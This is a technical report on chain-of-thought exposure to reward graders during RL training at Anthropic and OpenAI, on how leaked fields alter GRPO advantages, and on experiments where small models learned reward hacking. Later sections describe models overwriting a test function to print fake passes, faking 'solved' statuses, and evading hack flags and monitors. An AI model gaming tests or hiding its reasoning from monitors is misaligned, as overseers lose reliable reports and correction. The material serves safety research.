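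Two months later, Anthropic reported a much larger exposure. A technical error had allowed reward code to see chains of thought in about 8 per cent of the RL episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The error affected tasks in which the model operates a computer through its graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of STEM environments. It had also affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

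Anthropic gives the 8 per cent figure for Mythos Preview and no figure for the other two models. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, an outside assessment of a similar accident at OpenAI, applies the 8 per cent to all three, which may be right.

The two disclosures seem to describe separate faults, since the affected tasks are so different. If so, Anthropic reported one error in Opus 4.6 in the February card and missed a bigger one in the same model. Yet it had sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from across that training run and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to summarise them and rate them for surprising or concerning behaviour. The transcripts showed what the policy did, but not what the reward code received, which is where the fault lay. An error affecting one episode in twelve would have been hard to miss in a modest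 random sample of the reward code's inputs.

Anthropic has not published the faulty code, so outsiders cannot tell whether a prompt builder included too much of the record, a rule failed to remove the reasoning, or something else went wrong. The problem was concentrated in three kinds of task, which suggests a fault in code those environments shared or in a template their developers copied.

The April figures may also be out of date. Anthropic published another risk report in August 2026, and thezvi's commentary on it, *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), includes a section titled "Exposing the Chain of Thought Reasoning To Grading Pressure Quite a Lot".

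### Whether the exposure did harm

Reward code that can see the reasoning doesn't necessarily use it, and a chain of thought that doesn't affect the score is as harmless as an unused catch-all argument. In the public discussion of Anthropic's disclosure, some people argued that this was probably the case. They reasoned that the reward for office work and computer use should depend on the result, such as whether the model filled in a form correctly. The model's reasoning would then be irrelevant, and exposing it was sloppy but had no effect.

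The reply was that model graders seldom judge so narrowly. If the developer's grading instructions include general principles of good conduct, the grader will mark down a model that states an intent to misbehave in its reasoning. Even a grader told to judge only whether the model completed the task will lower the score if the model states a plan to cheat.

Anthropic's account supports the reply for at least part of the 8 per cent. Anthropic reports that the code which saw the reasoning included preference models "in some cases", and that this would have applied some supervision to the chains of thought. A preference model is trained to predict which of several responses people would prefer. It judges a text as a whole, without a fixed list of things to check, so there is little reason to think it would disregard the reasoning it was shown. But Anthropic does not break the 8 per cent down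 by type of scorer, so the share in which reasoning changed the reward could be anywhere from almost none to nearly all.

Even ordinary code that doesn't judge a model's reasoning can accidentally make the reward depend on it. For example, a program might check an answer about the median of 1, 2, 3 and 4 by searching the model's text for "2.5". If that text includes the reasoning, a model that considers 2.5, rejects it and answers 2 will still earn full reward.

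Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons. It thinks the error could plausibly have affected two abilities, reasoning without showing it in the text and keeping a secret while working on a task. Its tests suggest that Mythos Preview may control the content of its reasoning better than Opus 4.6 does, but the tests do not all agree, and Anthropic considers the ability low in absolute terms.

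An earlier result from SHADE-Arena, a test that instructs a model to carry out a secret side task along with its main one, looks suggestive. Anthropic found that the reasoning of Opus 4.6, which it names among the models affected by the error, referred to the side task 26 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for Opus 4.5, which it does not name. But the two models differ in many other ways, and the February card listed other possible explanations, including that Anthropic had trained the newer models on reasoning text from older ones. Separating the causes would require training the same model again without the exposure.

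Anthropic's tests for encoded reasoning do not settle the question either. For Opus 4.6, researchers trained one copy of the base model on 11,000 mathematics transcripts with their original reasoning and another on the same transcripts with the reasoning paraphrased. If the original wording had hidden information that the model needed, paraphrasing would have destroyed it and the second copy would have done worse. The two copies performed about equally well on a mathematics competition. This is good evidence against a hidden code in mathematical reasoning, but it does not show whether the model leaves things out, and neither disclosure reports that the exposed episodes were mainly in mathematics. The researchers also used a snapshot from before the end of training, while the smaller error occurred mostly in the later parts of training.

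The damage to Anthropic's safety case is probably limited, because the case does not depend much on the chain of thought being complete. Anthropic has "little confidence" that any frontier model gives a full and accurate account of its reasoning. It also relies on other evidence, such as monitoring its staff's use of the model. It judges that the errors it found in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes pose no significant safety risk at this level of capability, but that the same rigour would not be enough for more capable models.

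### Redwood's review of the exposure at OpenAI

OpenAI had a similar accident. According to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that reviewed OpenAI's investigation before publication, model graders had access to the policy's chain of thought in some of the RL training for recent OpenAI models. OpenAI discovered this after it built an automatic detection system and ran it on past training runs. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected graders scored 1.5 per cent of rollouts. Redwood could not tell whether this was a share of the whole RL run or of only one portion, so to be cautious it assumed the whole run.

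OpenAI offered two main pieces of evidence that the accident had little effect. It compared graders that saw the reasoning with graders that did not and found no easily measured effect on the rewards. It also tracked a monitorability score, which measures how well an observer can tell from the reasoning what a model is doing, and found that it stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI repeated the training for a second model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found the score unaffected, but it did not repeat the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

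Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. It judged that the evidence removed 80 per cent of the extra concern about deploying the models that the exposure alone would have caused. It also estimated a roughly 3 per cent chance that the training had led the models to leave worrying things, such as a misaligned goal, out of their reasoning. If that happened, OpenAI may have missed evidence of a problem, and later models trained on these models' outputs could inherit it.

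The remaining concern is that the comparison between graders could miss a small effect. Graders that saw the reasoning agreed with those that did not about as often as two graders without access agreed with each other when their prompts differed slightly. But a slight change of wording might easily produce disagreement on 3 per cent of trajectories, which would hide a further 1 per cent caused by the reasoning.

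A small effect on a grader's scores can still matter because training repeats it many times. Suppose a grader's scores vary randomly by about one point between readings, and seeing the reasoning lowers them by 0.01 points on average. Over 100 rollouts, the shift totals 1 point and the random variation about 10, so the shift would be hard to notice. Over a million rollouts, the shift totals 10,000 points and the random variation only about 1,000, because random errors partly cancel out. A training run may include far more rollouts than any comparison of graders.

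Redwood Research illustrates the worry with a hypothetical case in which the reasoning reveals a misaligned goal in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader lowers the score only for those. During training, such statements disappear, while the rest of the reasoning and the monitorability score stay the same. Redwood gives the overall share of trajectories involved as 1.5% × 0.1% = 1.5e-4, or 150 in a million, but the correct product is 1.5e-5, or 15 in a million.

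The error matters somewhat because Redwood goes on to argue that the RL run could have been so large that even 1.5e-4 of it would exceed the training in almost all published research on how quickly monitorability declines. The figure 1.5e-4 is correct if the reasoning affects 1 per cent of the graded trajectories, an assumption Redwood uses in a footnote. If the whole run was ten trillion tokens (the word fragments that models process), as Redwood guesses, that fraction is 1.5 billion tokens. In the hypothetical case, where the reasoning affects 0.1 per cent, the total would be 150 million. The correction makes the argument ten times weaker but does not refute it, since nobody outside OpenAI knows the real size of the run and nobody has established how much training it takes to change this feature of a model's reasoning.

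OpenAI did test how much training on reasoning it takes to change some other features, such as how confident the reasoning sounds. None of the amounts it tried was enough, and all but one of these experiments had more affected samples than any of the released models. Redwood Research finds this compelling for the features OpenAI studied. But features may change at different speeds, and a rare kind of statement could be more sensitive than a general tone. Redwood suggests a more informative measurement, which is the average difference in reward between graders with and without access to the reasoning, divided by the standard deviation of the reward during training. This would show how much of the training signal came from the reasoning.

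OpenAI staff told Redwood that they thought the hypothetical case was unlikely but could not share their reasons. They may well have read enough trajectories to know. Redwood notes that the published evidence looks very reasonable to readers who trust OpenAI on the points it left unexplained, but would not convince readers who suspect the company of reporting selectively.

Training can also influence reasoning text without accidental grading. Redwood points out that OpenAI sometimes trains models on the outputs of earlier ones, which can pass on any distortion in the earlier models' reasoning, and that rewarding a model's answers can also change how it reasons. Redwood thinks either effect could plausibly be about as large as that of the accidental grading. Anthropic reports something similar for Mythos Preview. Some of the transcripts from earlier models that Anthropic used as training examples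 had passed through filters that could see the chain of thought. The filters selected which examples the model would imitate, so they could shape its reasoning without computing a reward.

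## What a leaked field does to the policy update

Training uses rewards only to compute advantages, which determine the policy update. A leak can therefore change every reward in a run without affecting what the policy learns, but a leak that changes rewards by only a hundredth of a point can also determine the entire update for a task. The effect depends mostly on whether the field's value differs between attempts at the same task and whether the policy can change it.

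### From reward to advantage

GRPO comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which presented it as a cheaper way to get a baseline. The usual method at the time trained a second model, typically about as large as the policy, to predict rewards. GRPO instead takes the baseline from the group of attempts at the same task. The DeepSeekMath team sampled 64 attempts per question; TRL samples 8 by default. The advantage of attempt i is

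A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation,

where r_i is its reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. Every token of the attempt receives this same advantage. The examples below use the population standard deviation, which divides by the number of attempts. Software that divides by one less gets slightly smaller advantages with the same signs and proportions.

Suppose a leak adds a field e to the intended reward b with some weight λ, so that r_i = b_i + λe_i. Writing b̄ and ē for the group averages and σ for the standard deviation of the summed rewards, the advantage becomes

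A_i = [(b_i − b̄) + λ(e_i − ē)] / σ.

The field's overall level cancels out, leaving only its differences within the group. These differences affect the update both through the second term and through σ, which rescales the advantage of every attempt in the group.

### Fields that are constant within a task

A difficulty estimate belongs to the task, so all attempts in a group share it. If the estimate is added to the reward, it cancels, because e_i equals ē, which makes the second term zero and leaves σ unchanged.

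A positive multiplier k cancels too, because it scales the numerator and the denominator equally: k(r_i − mean) / (k × standard deviation) = A_i. One of the leaks in the training libraries therefore doesn't change the advantages. In that leak, a helper function multiplied the reward by one plus the difficulty estimate, which turned 0.9 into 1.17. Suppose four programs pass 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 of the hidden tests. The mean is 0.6, the standard deviation is 0.187, and the advantages are 1.60, 0, −0.53 and −1.07. Multiplying by 1.3 gives rewards of 1.17, 0.78, 0.65 and 0.52, with a mean of 0.78 and a standard deviation of 0.243, and the advantages stay the same.

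Overwriting the difficulty estimate changes the reward, so the estimate still leaks into the reward, but the policy learns exactly what it would have learned without the leak.

In practice the multiplier cancels only approximately. *AgentMath* (2025), on training a model to solve mathematics problems with tools, uses a version of the formula with a small constant added to the standard deviation for numerical stability. If that constant is 0.0001, the best program's advantage is 1.6027 without the multiplier and 1.6029 with it. The constant matters only when the multiplier is tiny. A multiplier of 0.0001 would shrink the advantages to about a sixth of their size.

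The multiplier must also be positive. If someone used 1 − 2d to favour easy tasks, where d is a difficulty estimate, the multiplier would be negative for every task with d above 0.5. This would reverse the order of the rewards on those tasks, and the policy would learn to fail them.

### When a constant field still matters

The field cancels only if it acts on the whole reward in the same way for every attempt. A threshold that depends on the field breaks this condition. Suppose the reward is 1 if a program's hidden pass rate reaches a threshold, and the code uses the difficulty estimate to set that threshold at 0.8 for easy tasks and 0.55 for hard ones. With the same four programs, the higher threshold gives rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the second program has an advantage of −0.58. With the lower threshold, its advantage is 1. The field's value therefore determines whether training encourages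 or discourages the second program, even though that value is the same for all four attempts.

A multiplier on only one term of the reward has a similar effect. Suppose one program scores 0.9 on tests and 0.4 on style, and another scores 0.7 on both. The second has the higher total, 1.4 to 1.3. If the test score alone is multiplied by one plus a difficulty of 0.8, the first has the higher total, 2.02 to 1.96. The leak therefore gives correctness more weight relative to style on hard tasks.

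The effect also depends on the algorithm, and many teams don't use the original formula. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that dividing by the group's standard deviation gives too much weight to tasks on which nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail, since their rewards vary least. Its variant, Dr. GRPO, subtracts the mean but leaves out the division. An added constant still cancels, but a multiplier now changes the size of the update. If the reward is multiplied by one plus the difficulty estimate, a task with an estimate of 0.9 gets about 1.7 times the weight of one with an estimate of 0.1. That weighting might be sensible, but the team would not know it was favouring hard tasks.

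Other methods compute the statistics over the whole batch, which contains many tasks. Take an easy task with a difficulty of 0.1 and a hard one with 0.9, each with one success (reward 1) and one failure (reward 0). Normalising all four rewards together gives these advantages:

| | Easy, success | Easy, failure | Hard, success | Hard, failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No leak | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Difficulty added | 0.16 | −1.41 | 1.41 | −0.16 |
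| Twice the difficulty added | −0.32 | −1.38 | 1.38 | 0.32 |

In the last row, the update discourages a success on the easy task and encourages a failure on the hard one. The leak still leaves the expected gradient, which is the direction of the update averaged over many samples, unchanged. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that subtracting a baseline preserves the expected gradient, and an unwanted constant acts like a badly chosen baseline. It pushes all attempts at a task up or down together, and because the probabilities of all possible attempts must sum to one, these pushes cancel on average. They do not cancel in any single update, so the leak mainly makes training noisier.

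Some schemes combine group and batch statistics. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) reports that taking the mean from the group and the standard deviation from the batch worked best in its experiments with Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes a method that first subtracts each group's mean and then standardises the results over the batch. The order matters when a field leaks. In the example above, adding the difficulty raises the standard deviation of the raw rewards from 0.5 to 0.64, which shrinks every advantage to 0.78. If the group means are subtracted first, the standard deviation stays at 0.5 and the leak doesn't change the advantages.

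| How the software normalises | Constant added | Positive multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Group mean, group standard deviation | cancels | cancels, almost exactly |
| Group mean, no division | cancels | changes the task's weight |
| Group mean removed first, then batch standard deviation | cancels | changes the task's weight |
| Group mean, standard deviation of the batch's raw rewards | rescales all advantages in the batch | changes the task's weight |
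| Batch mean, batch standard deviation | shifts the task's advantages | shifts them and changes the task's weight |

A harmless leak can therefore become harmful when someone changes a setting that seems unrelated. In TRL the setting is `scale_rewards`, which can be "group", "batch" or "none". Hugging Face warns that without scaling, the size of the updates depends directly on the raw rewards. Teams may well switch casually, because the choice often makes little visible difference. *Magistral* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from Mistral AI, compared normalisation within a group, within a minibatch and not at all, and found no significant difference in evaluation results or in the growth of answer length. Mistral chose minibatch normalisation to avoid overweighting easy and hard questions. A leaked multiplier that had cancelled under group normalisation would then have started to affect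 the updates.

### Fields that differ between attempts

Behaviour flags and held-out pass rates describe single attempts, so they don't cancel. To keep the numbers simple, suppose the team rewards the median task's visible tests, with 1 for passing all five and 0 otherwise. One group contains four attempts:

- an honest program that passes;
- a hack that exits before the tests run, which the monitor flags;
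- a hack that recognises the five visible inputs and prints stored answers, which the monitor misses because it looks for tampering;
- an honest program that fails.

The table shows the advantages before and after a leak that subtracts the flag from the reward.

| Attempt | Reward | Advantage | Reward minus flag | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest pass | 1 | 0.58 | 1 | 1 |
| Flagged hack | 1 | 0.58 | 0 | −1 |
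| Missed hack | 1 | 0.58 | 1 | 1 |
| Honest failure | 0 | −1.73 | 0 | −1 |

The flagged hack's advantage falls from 0.58 to −1, as intended. But the missed hack's advantage rises from 0.58 to 1, so training now reinforces it more strongly, although the hack itself hasn't changed. Some of this effect would occur under any algorithm, because probability taken from the flagged hack has to go to other responses. The honest failure's advantage also moves, from −1.73 to −1, so the policy gets the same correction for an honest failure as for sabotaging the tests.

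A different weight on the flag breaks that tie but creates other problems:

| Attempt | Half the flag | Twice the flag | Ten times the flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest pass | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Flagged hack | −0.30 | −1.51 | −1.72 |
| Missed hack | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Honest failure | −1.51 | −0.30 | 0.42 |

With a small penalty weight, an honest failure gets a lower advantage than a caught hack. With any weight above 3, the honest failure gets a positive advantage because the penalty pulls the group's mean reward below zero. In every column, the missed hack has the same advantage as the honest pass, and that advantage is higher than its original 0.58.

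Suppose the four behaviours (honest passes, flagged hacks, missed hacks and failures) start out equally common, and learning about one has no effect on the others. Without the leak, training in this idealised case eliminates failures and leaves the other three behaviours at a third of attempts each. Two thirds of attempts are then hacks, and the monitor flags half of those. Subtracting the flag from the reward also eliminates flagged hacks, leaving honest passes and missed hacks at half each. The leak therefore cuts the true rate of hacking from 67 to 50 per cent, while the flagged rate falls from 33 per cent to zero. Real policies do generalise from one hack to another, but this arithmetic cannot predict the direction, so researchers have had to measure it by training against such flags.

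The result also depends on the monitor. If it had flagged both hacks, the rewards would have been 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the honest pass would have had the only positive advantage, 1.73. If the flag enters the reward with the wrong sign, as it did when a line of code summed every number in a dictionary, the rewards are 1, 2, 1 and 0. The flagged hack then has an advantage of 1.41, and the honest pass has an advantage of zero.

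GRPO adds the rewards together and normalises the sum, so it cannot distinguish combinations with the same sum, such as the flagged hack and the honest failure. *GDPO* (2026) addresses this problem by normalising each reward within the group first, adding the results, and then normalising over the batch. The paper reports better convergence on both rewards, format and correctness, in a tool-calling task. In the group of four, however, GDPO would not help. The test results and the flag each single out one attempt, so both normalise to the same values, and the flagged hack and the honest failure both come out at −1.15 before the batch normalisation. With a second honest failure in the group, the flagged hack gets −1.18 and each failure −0.72, whereas GRPO would still treat them alike.

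No normalisation method can separate the missed hack from the honest pass, because their test results and flags are identical.

A held-out pass rate does distinguish them. Suppose that, on twenty held-out tests, the pass rate is 0.8 for the honest pass, 0 for the early exit, 0.2 for the program with stored answers and 0.6 for the honest failure. If a leak adds this rate to the visible-test reward, the rewards are 1.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 0.6, and the advantages are 1.50, −0.35, 0.12 and −1.27. For this group, the leak has improved the training signal, because the honest pass gets the strongest reinforcement and the missed hack, with its stored answers, gets almost none. But the leak makes the held-out pass rate a worse measure, because training now pushes it up directly. A team that only checks whether its models are improving may see the leak as a benefit for some time.

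### Small leaks in uniform groups

Under GRPO, a leak with a small weight can have a large effect when the intended rewards in a group are all equal. The first term of the numerator is then zero and σ is |λ| times the standard deviation of the field, so the size of the weight cancels. The resulting advantage is (e_i − ē) divided by the field's standard deviation, with the sign of λ.

This situation is common late in training. Suppose all four programs pass the visible tests, but three pass 19 of the 20 held-out tests and the fourth passes 18. Without a leak, all four rewards are 1, so the advantages are all 0 and the policy learns nothing from the group. With the held-out pass rate added, the rewards are 1.95, 1.95, 1.95 and 1.90, and the advantages are 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 and −1.73, the same as if three programs had passed and one had failed completely. A difference of one held-out test now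 affects the update as much as a complete failure would. This would still be true if the leak's weight were 0.01 instead of 1, and would change only if the weight were so small that the stability constant dominated the denominator.

The effect also occurs when rewards work as designed. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) points out that rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 get similar advantages to rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55, although the responses in the first group differ much more in quality. In *Part I*, training on easy data quickly made the rewards nearly uniform, and dividing by the tiny standard deviation produced updates large enough to destabilise training. On hard data, where rewards kept varying, the division made little difference.

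*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications* therefore subtracts the group mean and multiplies by a fixed factor of 6. With all other settings the same, this led to faster improvement and a higher peak reward than dividing by the standard deviation. It also keeps the effect of a leak proportional to the reward difference it causes. The program that fails one extra held-out test would get an advantage of −0.23, compared with −4.5 for a program that fails the visible tests while the other three pass.

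Small leaks into a model grader's score matter for the same reason. If a label in the grader's prompt raises the score by a tenth of a point, the effect will barely show in a group of answers of mixed quality, but in a group of equally good answers it may be the largest systematic difference between scores, with the grader's noise as the only other source of variation.

### Fields the policy can change

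The policy can change a behaviour flag only indirectly, but it can change other fields much more directly. It can raise a turn count by taking another turn. Its tools may write to the state that the reward function reads. Some agents finish a task by reporting a status such as "solved", which the software stores beside the measurements. In these cases, the reward has to be written as R(y, s, e(y)), because the field depends on what the policy did.

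TRL's guide includes a small example of the problem. Each task asks the model to raise a counter by a number from 1 to 6, using a tool that adds any whole number it is given. The reward is the counter's final value, so a model told to add 3 gets a reward of 3 for doing so and 1,000 for adding 1,000. Hugging Face labels this a dummy reward, and it serves only to show how the pieces connect. If seven attempts in a group of eight add 3 as instructed and one adds 1,000, the one that adds 1,000 gets an advantage of 2.65 and the others get −0.38 each. Adding 4 instead of 1,000 would have given the same advantages, so an attempt only has to score slightly higher than the rest of its group to benefit this much.

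*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyses such situations with causal influence diagrams. In these diagrams, square nodes are the agent's decisions, diamonds are what it is trying to maximise, and circles are all other relevant quantities. A solid arrow means that one quantity can affect another, and a dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides. The arrows never form a loop.

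On their definition, an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it is able to cause it and the event in turn raises the observed reward. This gives a simple test on the diagram. Changing a quantity can be an instrumental goal only if the quantity lies on a directed path from one of the agent's decisions to the reward. For the median task, three of the paths would look like this:

```
policy's actions → program → hidden test results → reward
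policy's actions → reported status → reward
difficulty estimate → reward
```

The designers want the policy to use the first path. The second path exists only if the status has leaked into the reward. In the third, the policy can't influence the difficulty estimate, because an earlier model fixed it before training began, but the estimate may still distort the update.

A diagram can rule out an incentive but cannot prove one. Everitt and colleagues stress that an arrow means only that one quantity can depend on another, and the actual function may ignore its input. For example, a reward function that accepts every dataset column would have an arrow from each column, including those it never uses.

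Everitt and colleagues define reward tampering as an agent inappropriately influencing the process that produces its reward. The agent may change the reward function itself or feed it false information. They illustrate both forms in a small grid where the task is to push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area.

In the first version, two tiles set whether rocks and diamonds count as plus or minus one, and stepping on a tile flips its setting. The settings start out wrong, rewarding rocks, and the agent can visit a user to have them corrected. The agent that earns the most reward instead sets both to plus one and collects everything. In the second version, the reward depends on what the agent's camera shows, and another tile adds a picture of a diamond to the view. The best strategy is to cover the whole view with pictures of diamonds and walk to the goal area.

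A false "solved" in the status field is tampering of the second form, since the field no longer has its usual connection to the state of the task. Everitt and colleagues would class padding the turn count as gaming a badly specified reward instead, because the extra turns happened and the count is accurate. The distinction has some practical use, as protecting the field better would stop the false status but not the extra turns. It makes no difference to the training signal, because changing the field raises the reward in both cases.

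Leaked fields are especially exposed to tampering because nobody protects them against it. A team will ask how the policy might fake a status report if it rewards the report on purpose, but has no reason to ask if it stores the status only for its charts.

GRPO doesn't require a policy to understand how its reward works or plan to exploit it. Everitt and colleagues don't assume this either, although talk of goals and incentives may suggest it. An attempt that happens to change the field gets a higher reward than the others in its group, and the update makes such attempts more common. The change has to happen at least once before the update can reinforce it. If one attempt in a thousand reports "solved" without solving anything, a batch of 1,024 attempts has about a 64 per cent chance of containing at least one.

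### Models that learned to rewrite their tests

Everitt and colleagues wrote in 2019 that RL agents still mostly lacked the capability for serious tampering. In *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, Wu and Tang (2026) observed such tampering in two small language models, Phi-4-mini-instruct (about 4 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (about 3 billion). They chose models that predate the routine use of RL with automatic checks in post-training, so that any hacking would come from their own experiment.

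The models trained with GRPO on medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode, a website for interview practice. They saw each problem's description and the first line of the function, but not the tests. A program earned a reward of 0.5 if it compiled and another 3 if it passed every test. In the experimental condition, a model could also overwrite `run_tests()`, the function that checks its program, though nothing in the prompt suggested that it should.

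Training went through three phases, which appeared in both models and with five different random seeds.

1. In roughly the first 10 steps, many attempts rewrote the test function, but with real checks that the model's own program then failed. They earned 0.5.
2. From about step 10 to step 25, the models turned to solving the problems. They seldom succeeded.
3. After about step 25 they went back to rewriting the tests, and now the new function simply printed a message that all tests had passed. This earned the full 3.5 and soon dominated training.

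Wu and Tang then compared these models with others trained the same way but without access to the test function. They measured hacking with the test function editable and programming ability with it locked.

| | Phi, trained without access | Phi, trained with access | Llama, trained without access | Llama, trained with access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking rate, LeetCode | 2.5% | 99.9% | 1.9% | 78.9% |
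| Problems solved, LeetCode | 15.2% | 1.2% | 6.8% | 1.9% |
| Problems solved, HumanEval | 68.2% | 57.3% | 48.7% | 43.2% |
| Problems solved, MBPP | 52.4% | 48.2% | 42.2% | 40.2% |

Both models also scored lower on HumanEval and MBPP, two programming benchmarks they did not train on, so the hacking seems to have displaced some of their ability to program. Relative to the starting scores, these drops were much smaller than those on LeetCode.

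Wu and Tang argue that the models returned to hacking because honest solutions earned reward too rarely. When the problems were easy or medium, Phi kept solving them and never returned to hacking, while the weaker Llama still did. Wu and Tang also limited how many correct programs could contribute to each update. As they lowered the limit from 50 to 10, both models stopped producing honest solutions sooner.

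The advantage formula predicts this. In a group of eight attempts with one successful hack, the hack has an advantage of 2.65 if the other seven fail, 0.77 if four of them succeed honestly, and zero if all seven do. A hack that earns no more than an honest solution gets strong reinforcement only where honest solutions are scarce, so a field the policy can change is most dangerous on hard tasks. Wu and Tang also suggest that the honest phase taught the models what acceptable output looks like, which made the later hack more effective. They may be right, but it may also be enough that one attempt eventually printed a success message and GRPO reinforced it.

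The models in this experiment overwrote the evaluator's code, in an environment that deliberately allowed it, so the experiment does not test leaked metadata. Wu and Tang also leave open whether larger models or other kinds of manipulation would show the same pattern. The result does show that a 3-billion-parameter model can find and exploit a way to alter its own evaluation within a few dozen updates, with no hint that one exists. Setting a status field to "solved" would be simpler than rewriting a function.

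Wu and Tang then tried to suppress the hacking by deliberately adding a measurement to the reward. They computed a score for "shortcut" thinking from each model's internal activations and used it to reduce the reward of high-scoring attempts before normalisation. The better of two versions lowered the hacking rates to 24.9 per cent for Phi and 15.1 per cent for Llama. They write that the score comes from the last token of the prompt, but presumably they mean the last token of the attempt. All attempts in a group share the prompt, so a score taken from the prompt would be constant within the group and the penalty would always be zero.

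They penalise only scores above the group's average, to avoid rewarding a policy for pushing its score down. The four attempts at the median task suggest that this precaution is incomplete. Penalising some members of a group lowers the mean reward, which raises the advantage of every unpenalised member, including any hack the score misses.

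## Behaviour flags used as penalties: what the experiments found

Some researchers have deliberately subtracted a behaviour flag from the reward, as a leak can do by accident. Their experiments show how much this penalty reduces hacking in a real policy and what happens to the flag. A real policy can generalise from one hack to another in ways that the calculation with four attempts could not predict.

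### A replaceable test function

In *Steering RL Training*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025) trained Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with 4 billion parameters, on medium and hard LeetCode problems. They told the model in the prompt that a function called `run_tests()` would evaluate its solution, but not that a function of that name in its answer would replace the real one. Wu and Tang gave their models the same loophole. A correct solution earned 3 points and proper formatting another 0.5, so a hack could earn the same 3.5 points as an honest solution. Training ran for 200 steps of GRPO, with 16 attempts at each problem and 256 attempts per step.

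The team counted an answer as a hack if it passed the model's own test function but failed the real tests. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09 per cent of its answers. In every run without a countermeasure, it found the loophole within about 80 to 100 steps. On new problems after training, 79 per cent of its answers were hacks, and another 14 per cent were correct solutions that still replaced the test function. The new prompts used different names for the function, so the model had learned more than a single function name.

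The team then tried two ways of using a flag that marks hacking. The penalty subtracted 3 points from each flagged answer. The filter dropped flagged answers before the software computed the advantages, so they contributed nothing to the update. The filter does not change any reward, so it is not a leak under the definition that compares rewards. But the flag still influences the update, so it is no longer evaluation-only, and a check of rewards alone would miss this.

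The table includes four kinds of flag. The perfect flag applied the team's own definition, and the simulated flag was the perfect flag with some labels flipped at random. The probe was a small classifier that read the model's internal activations. The model grader was Claude Haiku 4.5.

| Flag | Hacking with the penalty | Hacking with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | about 0% | 0.9% |
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 15% on average, one run hacked | more than with the penalty |
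| Probe, about 80% accurate during training | 0%, no run hacked | one run hacked |
| Model grader, about 50% accurate during training | reduced | two runs hacked |

Some hacking occurred despite the perfect filter because the filter removed only full hacks. Answers that replaced the test function and also solved the problem stayed in and earned full reward, so replacing the function became more common, and some of the later replacements were hacks. A penalty discourages hacking because a hack that earns 0.5 in a group with honest solutions has a negative advantage.

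When the flag makes mistakes, filtering does less harm than a penalty. Penalizing an honest answer teaches the policy to avoid whatever that answer did, whereas filtering it out only wastes the answer. At equal flag accuracy, models trained with the filter solved about 2.3 percentage points more problems than models trained with the penalty. But a filter that discards too much is risky. In one run, it removed more than half of all attempts, and the hacks it missed came to dominate the few that remained.

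A penalty might also prevent harm outside the task. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied how reward hacking can lead to broader misbehaviour. According to *Steering RL Training*, they found that a penalty based on a perfect flag was effective against that misbehaviour in a large model. Both results depend on a perfect flag, though, and a team can build one only for a hack it already knows about.

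### Why a 90 per cent accurate flag can fail

With a penalty of 3, a hack earns a reward of 0.5 if the flag catches it and 3.5 if not. If the flag catches 90% of hacks, the average reward for a hack is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8. An ordinary wrong answer earns 0.5, so hacking still earns a higher reward on average when the policy cannot solve the problem.

Whether hacking earns more than honest attempts depends on how often the honest attempts succeed. If a share p of them succeed and the flag wrongly penalises one in ten, they earn 0.5 + 3p − 0.3 on average, which equals the 0.8 earned by hacking when p is 0.2. GRPO compares attempts at the same problem, so hacking is the better strategy on any problem that the policy solves less than 20 per cent of the time. Qwen3-4B initially succeeded in about 20 per cent of its attempts at the training problems on average, so many of the problems must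 have been below this threshold. With a flag that is 70 per cent accurate, the threshold rises to 60 per cent.

A larger penalty would help. At 4 points, the average hack earns −0.1, which is less than honest attempts earn even if they all fail. However, honest solutions that are wrongly flagged would also lose more. A team that adds a penalty deliberately can work out these effects beforehand, but when the flag leaks into the reward by accident, no one has chosen the size of the penalty.

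### Three runs per condition

Each condition had only three runs, and most runs either stayed free of hacking or ended with hacking in 40 to 60 per cent of answers. The 15 per cent average for the simulated flag presumably comes from one run at about 45 per cent and two near zero, with no run close to the average.

Three clean runs out of three are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 63 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. The evidence for a difference between penalties and filters is not much stronger. Each method was run three times on each of five flags, and hacking exceeded 20 per cent in four of the 15 filter runs and one of the 15 penalty runs. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time.

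The small numbers are probably due to cost. On the funding page *mitigating reward hacking through rl training interventions*, Wong puts the computing bill at $7,909. A user of the code writes on the same page that it replicates. This supports the basic finding that the model learns to hack, but not necessarily each comparison between flags.

The flags' accuracy also fell by about 16 points over training in runs where the policy hacked the reward, while in the other runs it fell only slightly or rose. The team suspected that the policy was learning to write answers that the flags misjudged, but had too few runs to be sure.

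### What the reported hack rate measures

For the perfect flag, the penalty and the reported hack rate use the same definition of a hack. A rate of about zero therefore shows that the policy stopped doing what the penalty punished, but not that it stopped cheating, because both measures would miss other kinds of cheating. The definition is narrow even for this loophole, since it excludes failed hacks and correct answers that replace the test function.

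The result is better than this suggests. The team also counted how many new problems each model solved with the loophole closed, and the models trained with the perfect flag solved more than a model trained without the loophole. The team was surprised by this and could not explain it. A policy that had merely exchanged one hack for another would probably have done badly on these problems.

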